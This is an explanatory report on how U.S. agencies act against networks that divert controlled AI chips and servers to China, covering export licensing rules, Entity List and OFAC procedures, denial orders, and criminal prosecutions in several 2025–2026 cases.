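# U.S. enforcement against AI chip diversion: the Entity List, OFAC sanctions, indictments and Validated End User status

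## What is a chip diversion network, and who in the U.S. government can act against it?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. A company that wants to send such a chip, or a server containing one, to a restricted destination or buyer must first apply for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the U.S. rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS applies a presumption of denial to most advanced chips bound for China, meaning it refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it.

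Diversion is the delivery of a controlled item to a place, user or use that its export authorization did not cover. The people and firms that carry it out form a diversion network, which typically includes a buyer in China, one or more companies that pose as the final customer, and freight firms in a third country. In a case brought in March 2026, U.S. prosecutors alleged that insiders at the seller also took part.

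### One shipment, step by step

The chain begins with a chip designer such as Nvidia, which is based in California. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's H200 processor in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). U.S. law still applies to the chip because the foreign direct product rule brings foreign-made items under the EAR when they are made with certain U.S. technology or software.

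A designer's sale to a server maker is normally lawful. It becomes unlawful if the designer knows that the goods are headed for an unlicensed user, and "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer from a company's refusal to look. A designer can learn only a limited amount from its own books, and a billing address proves little about whether chips were diverted. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore had risen 80% to $10.1 billion. But according to Nvidia's securities filing, products billed to Singapore are "almost always shipped elsewhere", and 99% of the controlled data-center revenue billed there came from U.S.-based customers.

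The server maker is better placed to detect diversion because it has a named customer and a delivery address, and can ask to inspect the site. In the March 2026 case, prosecutors in Manhattan accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun of conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. An Associated Press report, Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026), identifies the server maker in the case as the U.S. company Super Micro Computer and one of the accused as a senior vice president there. The FBI says the men used fabricated documents and staged equipment to get through inventory audits.

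Rubenfeld (2026), in *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges*, describes repeated deception of both Super Micro's own compliance staff and U.S. export officials. If prosecutors prove this, a senior executive knew everything about shipments on which the compliance office had been deceived. Super Micro is not a defendant. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the company said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating.

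The reseller or front company comes next and presents itself as the final customer. Reselling is legal, and many resellers are legitimate. The offense is lying about who will use the servers and then handing them over without a license, since the EAR cover a change of user within one country as well as a shipment across a border. The front company's owners know who the real user is. Its bank might also know, as might a seller who asks how a new company with little business of its own is paying for the order.

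The goods then pass through a third country. Sending them on to China is a "reexport", which requires a U.S. license even when the sender, carrier and port are all foreign. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* describes a separate case in Georgia, in which three men allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand. They are charged with conspiracy, which does not require that any chip reached China.

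Customs officers in the transit country see the declarations but may have no local law to apply. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), Malaysia gave its officers such a law in July 2025, when it introduced permits for high-performance U.S. AI chips that leave or pass through the country. U.S. officials can also make an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are in the right place and with the right party. The visit confirms only what is present that day, which is why the allegation of staged equipment matters.

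The chain ends with a user in China. Anyone who knowingly takes delivery of diverted goods breaks U.S. law, but U.S. agents cannot make arrests in China, so enforcement falls mostly on people and companies further up the chain. They can also be out of reach, as Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, was still a fugitive when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the March case in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

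### Which chips and servers need a license

Entry 3A090 of the U.S. control list covers the controlled chips, entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them, and related entries ending in ".z" cover other equipment with the chips inside. Nvidia's H200 and its newer Blackwell and Rubin families are controlled, as are AMD's MI325X and MI350X. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in June that buying a whole server instead of a bare chip does not avoid the license requirement, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026).

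Since November 19, 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect, an exporter of these items needs a license in any of the following situations:

- The destination is Macau or a country in one of three groups in the EAR: D:1, D:4 or D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a U.S. arms embargo and includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.
- The destination is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files the required reports.
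- The buyer, wherever it is outside the United States, has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The exporter knows that the items will go into a data center, anywhere, that supplies such companies with a significant volume of computing power.

A shipment to a party on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) public list of restricted parties, also needs a license. In July 2026, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a favored group. A shipment to an Emirati company therefore no longer needs a license because of its destination, but a shipment to a Chinese company's Emirati subsidiary still needs one.

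In 2026, there was a scare over whether the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad still applied. BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, moved it to a different section of the regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on May 29, 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement had applied throughout.

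Beijing objected to the guidance, but lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) read it as a clarification rather than a new curb. That reading fits the regulatory history, but it is less clear that exporters understood the law that way. Tech Times, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a dispute among Trump administration officials over whether their policy had left a gap of nearly 18 months. (Only about a year separates the May 2025 announcement from the guidance.) This doubt matters in criminal cases because a conviction under ECRA requires willfulness, and defendants who sold to a Chinese subsidiary during that year can argue that they honestly misunderstood the law. BIS let bona fide data center operators keep using chips they already had until further notice.

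### The H200 exception

The policy toward China has loosened for one class of chip. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and on January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the change into force with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews license applications case by case if the chip's memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

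Under these strict conditions, a company may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States before export, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country, where they incur a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

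The opening for H200s also covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A reexport from Singapore to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, as does a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China's import controls then limited deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries went ahead in August 2026 under licenses that China grants case by case. By November, some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then said that it had stopped shipping them. An H200 in a Chinese data center is therefore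 no longer evidence of diversion by itself, and investigators have to show that the particular unit arrived outside a license.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the whole diversion chain by renting remote access to chips that stayed in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

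The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that route. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while the agency collects comments. The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million TPP in total, which takes more than 570 H200-class chips to reach. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centers are counted together, and the control also applies when a center takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users, is exempt if the operator files reports. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the agency's assertions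 about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable", which is understandable given the 2009 opinion.

The license requirement for the five countries matters more to the diversion chain. BIS chose them because of what it called a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and will review applications case by case. Previously, a shipment to a front company in Malaysia appeared lawful, and the government had to show that the exporter knew the goods would go to a prohibited user or be shipped onward. Now shipping to Malaysia without a required license is itself a violation, wherever the servers go next. The exception for U.S.-headquartered companies mostly exempts American cloud providers in those countries, while local competitors have to apply. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status under U.S. export rules for governments that tolerate evasion. The rule also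 formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The agencies

BIS has licensing officers, and special agents in its Office of Export Enforcement investigate violations. The agency can also send a company an unpublished "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular export now needs a license.

Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. U.S. attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts, bring most of them, with help from export-control specialists in the department's National Security Division. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) treats chip diversion as a counterintelligence matter, and Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, handles smuggling. These agencies routinely work together on cases. In a Texas prosecution announced by the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), BIS and Homeland Security agents from Dallas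 worked with FBI agents from New York and Washington, and lawyers from Houston's federal district and department headquarters prosecuted the case. The Justice Department also leads the criminal investigation into chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions. It has no part in licensing chips, but it can freeze the property of a person or company and forbid Americans to deal with them. The Treasury's influence goes beyond OFAC. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its own November rule, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's coordinating body for security policy. This suggests that the agency with formal authority over a rule does not always make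 the decision to issue it.

The government has four main tools against a network. It can add members to the Entity List or to OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List). It can also charge them with crimes and, if a court agrees, keep the indictment sealed at first. The March 2026 indictment was under seal for two days, according to the dates in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Finally, the government can withdraw Validated End User (VEU) status, which lets a pre-approved foreign recipient receive specified items without a license for each shipment. The End-User Review Committee in the table, an interagency body, decides on Entity List additions and VEU status.

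| Tool | Who decides | Standard of proof | Whom it binds | Immediate effect | Public? | How it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List addition | End-User Review Committee | Reasonable cause, from specific facts | Anyone handling items under the EAR | License needed, often with presumption of denial | Yes | Committee decision to remove or amend |
| OFAC sanctions | OFAC | Reason to believe the target meets the legal criteria | U.S. persons, and dealings with a U.S. link | Frozen property, ban on dealings | Yes | OFAC delisting or court order |
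| Criminal charges | Grand jury, at a prosecutor's request | Probable cause to indict; beyond reasonable doubt to convict | The defendants | Exposure to arrest and trial | Yes, unless under seal | Dismissal, acquittal or successful appeal |
| VEU withdrawal | End-User Review Committee | Committee's judgment of risk | Exporters supplying that recipient | Return to ordinary license rules | Yes | New authorization by the committee |

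## What does an Entity List addition do, and how is it decided?

BIS started the Entity List in 1997 to name foreign organizations linked to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. A rule from BIS (2008) widened the grounds for adding a party and set out how a listed party can ask to be removed. The list now covers foreign parties that act against U.S. national security or foreign policy, including by diverting advanced chips.

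### From an agency's proposal to a published rule

The End-User Review Committee decides on every addition, change and removal. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury joins "where appropriate", according to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Commerce chairs it. The Justice Department has no seat or vote, so prosecutors who are investigating a company can only ask the committee to wait or to hurry.

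Any member agency can start the process by sending the chair a proposal, and the committee also reviews the whole list once a year, according to BIS. The committee has 30 days to vote after the chair circulates a proposal unless every member agrees to wait longer, so a single agency can force a vote. The deadline does not cover the time an agency spends investigating a company before it makes a proposal, which can be years.

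An addition needs a majority vote of the member agencies. If the Defense Department proposed adding a Malaysian reseller, with Energy in favor and Commerce and State against, the tie would send the proposal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a panel of assistant secretaries. An agency that loses a vote can also appeal to that panel, then to the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. Most listings probably never go that far, but any one member can take a contested listing to the President if it keeps appealing.

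Removal is harder because it takes a unanimous vote. The listed company writes to the chair with its reasons, and the member agencies vote on the request under the same deadlines. If even one agency objects, such as Energy, the company stays on the list unless another agency appeals and wins at a higher level. The company has no such right of appeal, and the answer it receives is the government's final decision on the request.

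After the committee votes to add a party, BIS drafts the entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, without further interagency review. The committee has already decided how strict the entry will be, including which items need a license and how BIS will treat license applications. The public gets no advance notice or chance to comment, because section 1762 of ECRA exempts these decisions from the usual rulemaking procedure. Advance notice would also give the target time to stock up before the restrictions take effect.

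A listing can take effect when BIS files the rule for public inspection, before the rule is officially published. The listing of Megaspeed and six other companies took effect on November 23, 2026, the day BIS filed the rule. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives November 25 as the official publication date.

BIS often lets goods already in transit complete the trip. In October 2025, shipments that had qualified to travel without a license and were aboard a carrier on October 8 had until November 7 to arrive, according to *US Adds 29 Risky Entities to Export Blacklist Shake-Up*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA. Such a grace period does not cover shipments of advanced chips that already needed a license.

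### How much evidence the committee needs

*Part 744—Control Policy* in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has taken part in activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American lawyers know the phrase "specific and articulable facts" from *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 Supreme Court decision on when police may stop and frisk someone. In that setting it means less than probable cause, the standard for an arrest or an indictment. Officials need more than a hunch and must have facts they could state and defend, but they do not have to show that anyone broke the law.

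The committee can add a company to the Entity List based on risk alone. For example, a year-old company in Kuala Lumpur might order 2,000 servers for a data center with enough electricity for 200, and its director might have previously run a listed company. These facts wouldn't prove diversion, and a prosecutor would have trouble getting a conviction with them, but they would probably be enough for a listing.

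The regulation gives examples of conduct that can justify a listing, and two of them fit diversion well. One is obstructing an end-use check by refusing entry, stalling or giving false information. The other is conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR. In September 2025, the committee listed an Indian company, AR Sales, on both grounds. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2025), the company had diverted or tried to divert U.S. goods to Russia, and its evasive behavior had kept officials from making proper end-use checks.

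A company can also be listed through no fault of its own if its government persistently refuses to let U.S. officials carry out a check. BIS then cannot tell whether the company is complying, and the committee may treat that as a significant risk.

The committee may not use these grounds to list a U.S. person, a term that covers American citizens and companies organized under U.S. law. The government must therefore use criminal charges, civil penalties or a denial order against a California server maker or an American manager who helps a front company.

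### Why listed companies rarely win in court

In ECRA, Congress also exempted BIS's export-control decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company therefore cannot ask a judge to overturn its listing merely because the evidence was weak or the reasoning poor. It can still argue that the listing violated the Constitution or that BIS went beyond the powers Congress gave it.

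The second argument failed in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had listed a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang, and the company argued that ECRA did not permit listings on human rights grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. The judges said the company would have to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific command in the statute, and they thought it probably could not. A chip reseller would have an even weaker case, because preventing the diversion of controlled technology is close to ECRA's central purpose.

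A company that the committee listed by mistake has to persuade the same agencies that listed it, and removal, unlike listing, requires all of them to agree. The government can reasonably answer that some of the evidence is secret and that a slower process would give companies time to divert chips. But a listing by itself is weak evidence that a company diverted anything, because the standard of proof is low, the company gets no prior hearing, and there is almost no court review.

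### What changes for a listed company

The license requirement applies when the listed party is the buyer, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. According to BIS, license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without applying for a license, are almost entirely unavailable. The requirement applies to sellers in any country. For example, if a used server is subject to the EAR, a dealer in Singapore needs a U.S. license to sell it to a listed company across town.

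Many entries cover "all items subject to the EAR", which includes ordinary goods such as laptops and power supplies as well as controlled chips. For some companies, the committee also adds a footnote 4 designation, which extends the license requirement to more foreign-made goods that depend on U.S. technology. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology received this designation in September 2025 for their part in producing high-performance computing chips, including AI chips, according to the Federal Register (2025).

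For a buyer in China, a listing has a limited effect on access to advanced chips, because BIS already refuses most applications to send them there. It can still end the buyer's chance of getting H200s under license and cut off ordinary goods that used to need no license. A listing used to matter more for companies in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, because many of them could receive the most advanced chips without a license until November 2026. Listing one of them now mainly changes the review of its suppliers' license applications from case-by-case to a presumption of denial and extends the license requirement to everything else under the EAR.

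A listing also makes later violations easier to prove. Without one, the government may have to show that a seller knew where the chips would end up. Once a company's name is on a public list, BIS can fine a seller for supplying it without a license, even if the seller never checked. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that all but one of the seven export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June stemmed from Entity List violations. (Criminal cases still require willfulness.)

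A listing does not by itself freeze a company's money, lead to arrests or recover chips. The company keeps its bank accounts and can keep running its servers, and Americans can still buy from it and pay what they owe it. Suppliers do need a license to send it replacement parts that are subject to the EAR, so it may find its equipment harder to maintain, and some banks and customers will stop dealing with it out of caution. If a network has already delivered its chips to China, a listing can only make its next order harder to fill.

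### Inspur and the subsidiary gap

For most of the list's history, an entry applied to the legal entity it named and did not automatically cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, even one the listed parent controlled. BIS treated the link to a listed parent as a warning sign, and exporters had to make sure that the goods were not really for the parent. If they were satisfied, they could sell to the subsidiary as they would to any other company in the same country.

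BIS can list a parent company without listing its subsidiaries, as it did with Inspur Group, a large Chinese computing company. It listed the group in March 2023 for acquiring or trying to acquire U.S. goods in support of China's military modernization. Much of the group's server business was in a separate subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, which trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange and is one of the world's largest server makers. BIS did not list that company until March 2025, when it added six Inspur subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan.

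Because of the gap, sellers could supply Inspur's subsidiaries with chips just below the control thresholds without a license, but needed one to send the same chips to the listed parent. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall below the October 2022 limits, and companies could send them to China without a license until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. The H20 fell below the new limits and could be sent without a license until April 2025. The gap did not affect Nvidia's best chips, which already needed a license for any buyer in China.

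A two-year wait is hard to justify on policy grounds. The largest subsidiary's published annual reports named Inspur Group as its controlling shareholder, so the agencies could find the connection without an investigation and needed only a proposal and a majority vote to add the subsidiaries.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

In September 2025, BIS tried to close the gap for all listed companies at once. Its Affiliates Rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. BIS based the threshold on "longstanding Department of the Treasury practice" in sanctions (Federal Register, 2025). The rule took effect the day BIS filed it.

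Ownership can be direct or indirect, and BIS (2025) adds together the shares of different listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 20 percent, the restrictions apply to the firm. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If listed company A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C, then both B and C are restricted. Because A's stake makes B restricted, B's full 50 percent share of C counts, rather than the 30 percent that comes from multiplying the two shares.

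When an affiliate's owners face different license requirements, the strictest set applies. An exporter who knows that a listed company has a stake, but not how large the stake is, must find out or get a license before shipping, unless a license exception is available. The size can be hard to determine because Chinese ownership records are not always easy to obtain. An affiliate can ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's entry.

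Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule added controls on 20,000 companies in China alone. But Inspur Group controls Inspur Electronic Information with only about a third of the shares, which would not have triggered the rule on its own. The committee would still have had to list the server maker by name.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. On November 10, 2025, BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). The restrictions were due to return automatically on November 10, 2026, unless BIS acted (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). In a notice filed on November 5, 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason for choosing that date (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls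 for Affiliates*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, the older approach applies, so Entity List restrictions on a parent company apply to its subsidiary only if BIS names the subsidiary too. The suspended 50 percent rule could return within weeks if BIS does nothing. It is easy to mistake for current law because its text still appears in the online version of section 744.11, though it has no legal force during the suspension.

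### Is-informed letters, denial orders and the Unverified List

BIS can interrupt a trade more quickly than by a committee vote. Its fastest tool is the is-informed letter, which can cover a single shipment or all sales of specified items to one customer. A senior BIS official can give the notice orally but must follow up in writing within two working days. Since March 2021, BIS has also restricted transactions meant to get around a listed party's license requirement. An official can use a letter to stop sales to a company that appears to be acting as a front for a listed one, whoever legally owns it.

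An is-informed letter can also stop a shipment already in transit, because the exporter may not proceed any further without a license. A new Entity List addition, by contrast, often comes with a grace period. That difference could determine whether chips in servers already on their way to Malaysia reach China.

The suspected company may never learn that BIS has sent such a letter, which helps investigators stop a delivery without alerting the network. Letters to public companies are harder to keep secret. In August 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before BIS published general controls. The public found out because Nvidia disclosed the notice in a securities filing. Nvidia disclosed a similar notice about the H20 in April 2025. The main weakness of a letter is that it binds only those who receive it. If BIS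 writes to one distributor, a competitor that has not received a letter may still be able to make the sale.

A temporary denial order is also fast, but it is public and much broader. The head of export enforcement at BIS can issue one without hearing from the target if the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. It bars the target from taking part in any transaction involving items under the EAR, and bars others from supplying it with such items. An order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. BIS used these orders against Russian airlines in 2022, after they flew aircraft into Russia without the required licenses. Unlike the Entity List, an order can name an American company, so it is more useful against a corrupt seller inside the United States. The target can appeal to an administrative law judge, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

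Denial orders require an imminent violation, so they suit cases in which agents know another delivery is coming and are a poor fit for a network whose last known shipment was a year ago. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened foreign persons involved in evasion with "temporary export prohibitions" as well as Entity List designations, which suggests it wants to keep a quick option for chip cases.

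The milder Unverified List covers foreign companies that BIS cannot vouch for because officials could not complete an end-use check, for reasons outside the U.S. government's control. A company on this public list can no longer receive goods under license exceptions. For goods that need no license, it must give the seller a signed statement naming the end use, end user and final destination, and must promise to cooperate with checks on its transactions from the past five years. A dishonest company could lie in the statement, but investigators could then use the signed document against it.

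A company on the Unverified List can be moved to the Entity List. Under an October 2022 BIS policy, if a foreign government delays an end-use check for 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS begins the process of adding it to the Entity List. A network that relies on an uncooperative host government can gain at least four months to move many more servers.

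### Can a network simply set up a new company?

Critics of the Entity List point out that registering a company takes days, while adding one to the list takes weeks at best. A diversion network can stop using a listed company and order its next servers through a new firm with a different director and no history of violations. Even if the Affiliates Rule were in force, it might not help, because the new firm's owner on paper may be a friend or employee with no recorded link to the listed company.

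A listed company that changes its name is still the same legal entity, so the restrictions still apply. However, it may be able to evade them if sellers only compare names against the list. Koren and Spicher describe Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain U.S. electronics for Iranian weapons. The company took new names in 2022 and 2024 that had no obvious connection to the old one, and BIS amended the entry each time.

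BIS can respond to new front companies by adding them to the Entity List as it finds them. It can also list an address without naming a company, so that the license requirement applies to every firm that uses the address. It started doing this in June 2024 with eight addresses in Hong Kong. Changing fronts also burdens the diversion network, which must find new bank accounts, new freight agents and perhaps a new supplier. Any careful seller should question a company with no history that wants several hundred million dollars' worth of servers.

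This reply is reasonable, but it depends on BIS keeping the list up to date. Koren and Spicher calculate that BIS added parties every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. But between October 2025 and June 26, 2026, it added none, the longest such gap since 2008. A front company set up in the autumn of 2025 could have traded through the following spring with no risk of being listed. BIS could still have used is-informed letters during those months, but outsiders cannot tell how often it did.

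The November 2026 rule has since reduced the problem in the five countries it singles out, because a new front company there needs a license for advanced chips from its first day. The network's obvious next move is to set up outside those five countries, where BIS would again have to find the new company before listing it.

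## How does a criminal case work, and why are some charges kept sealed?

Criminal charges are the only enforcement tool that can put the organizer of a diversion network in jail. A jailed organizer is harder to replace than a listed company, which a network can replace within days. But criminal charges require more proof than the government's other tools, and they lead to a trial only if U.S. agents can arrest the defendant or a foreign government will hand the person over. To improve the chances of an arrest, prosecutors can ask a court to seal a charge, keeping it secret until the defendant is within reach.

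### Charges and maximum sentences

Prosecutors in chip cases usually combine several charges, so a case can survive even if the jury rejects one of them.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Violating ECRA, or conspiring to violate it | The defendant willfully exported, reexported or transferred a controlled item without a required license, or agreed to do so | 20 years |
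| Smuggling goods from the United States | The defendant knowingly sent goods abroad illegally, or handled them knowing that someone intended to | 10 years |
| Conspiracy under the general federal statute | Two or more people agreed to commit a federal crime or to defraud the United States, and one of them acted on the agreement | 5 years |
| Money laundering | The defendant dealt in the proceeds of certain crimes, or moved money across the border to promote one | 20 years |
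| Filing false export information | The defendant knowingly gave false or misleading details in an export declaration | 5 years |

Defrauding the United States includes deceiving an agency to stop it from doing its job, even if no money is involved. The charge can therefore fit someone who shows BIS inspectors dummy servers or invents a customer to get detained chips released.

Money laundering charges can cover money that the buyer earned honestly, because a payment from abroad counts as laundering if its purpose is to promote smuggling. In a Florida case, four people allegedly used a sham real estate company to send Nvidia chips to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the company received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Bank records also make a transfer easier to prove than the arrival of a particular server in Shenzhen.

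According to the Department of Justice, Hon Ning Ho, one of the Florida defendants, faces 18 counts, including ten related to money laundering. The maximum terms add up to 330 years. A judge is unlikely to impose anything close to that, because federal judges start from advisory sentencing guidelines and often let the sentences for a single scheme run at the same time.

Even the maximum sentence for a single charge can be unclear. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* put Fanyue Gong's maximum for conspiring to smuggle at ten years. Gong is a defendant in Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas case. The complaint cites both the smuggling statute, which carries up to ten years, and the general conspiracy statute, which carries up to five. A conviction for conspiracy alone would therefore carry at most five years.

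ECRA also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A court can fine a company up to twice what it gained from the crime and put it on probation. Courts can order defendants to forfeit the goods and the profits, and BIS can bar a convicted person from exporting for up to ten years.

### Proving willfulness

A violation of ECRA is a crime only if it is willful. Courts generally follow the Supreme Court's reading of that word in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing. The defendant must have known that the conduct was illegal, but need not have known which law it broke. For example, it is not enough for a prosecutor to show that a freight agent knew there were Nvidia chips in the boxes, but the prosecutor does not have to show that the agent had ever heard of entry 3A090.

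The best evidence usually comes from the defendants' own messages. In the Georgia case, which involves an alleged plan to send servers to China through Thailand, Matthew Kelly allegedly called China "a banned country for distribution" in a draft message to possible partners. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Stanley Yi Zheng replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and warned that the draft would draw the U.S. government's attention. If the messages are authentic, both men will find it hard to argue that they thought the sales were legal.

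A supplier's warning can also give prosecutors evidence of what a buyer knew. In January 2024, the California hardware company told the third defendant, Tommy Shad English, that U.S. firms could not sell to businesses with headquarters in China. The company also said it was "odd" that nobody from the supposed Thai customer was on the email thread. Three months later, English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a different Thai company. After the January warning, he could hardly claim ignorance.

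The evidence is weaker against people who do routine work. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Gong, describes a worker who stuck false labels on chips in New Jersey. The worker told agents that Gong had never explained the purpose, but that he suspected it "was not a good thing" and had seen videos about the export ban. A jury can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but not mere carelessness, and a vague suspicion falls between the two. A worker like this may be more useful to prosecutors as a witness than as a defendant.

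The smuggling statute says "fraudulently or knowingly" instead of "willfully", but most courts still require proof that the defendant knew the export was illegal in some way.

### Complaints, indictments and informations

A federal case often begins with a complaint, a sworn statement in which an agent sets out the evidence. A magistrate judge who finds probable cause can issue an arrest warrant the same day. This makes a complaint useful when a suspect is about to leave the country or a shipment is about to move.

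The government cannot try someone for a felony on a complaint alone. After an arrest, it normally has 30 days to obtain an indictment, though the parties can agree to extend the deadline. The Georgia complaints date from March 20, 2026. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

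A grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens can issue an indictment only if at least 12 of them vote for it. They meet in private and usually hear only the prosecution's evidence. The Fifth Amendment gives anyone accused of a serious federal crime the right to a grand jury indictment.

A defendant can waive the right to a grand jury indictment, and the prosecutor can then file an information, which is a charge made without a grand jury vote. Defendants rarely waive this right without getting something in return, so an information in a felony case usually means that the defendant has agreed to plead guilty.

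A superseding indictment replaces an earlier one in the same case. Prosecutors use it to add defendants or new facts as evidence comes in. For example, the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced on December 8 that prosecutors had added Shuwei Shao as a defendant in the New York server case. The first public indictment in a smuggling case may therefore name only some of the people prosecutors eventually charge.

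### How a court seals an indictment

Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 6(e)(4) allows sealed indictments. When a grand jury returns an indictment, the prosecutor can ask the magistrate judge who receives it to keep it secret until the defendant is in custody or on pretrial release. If the judge agrees, the clerk seals the indictment, and nobody may reveal that it exists except as needed to issue or carry out an arrest warrant or summons.

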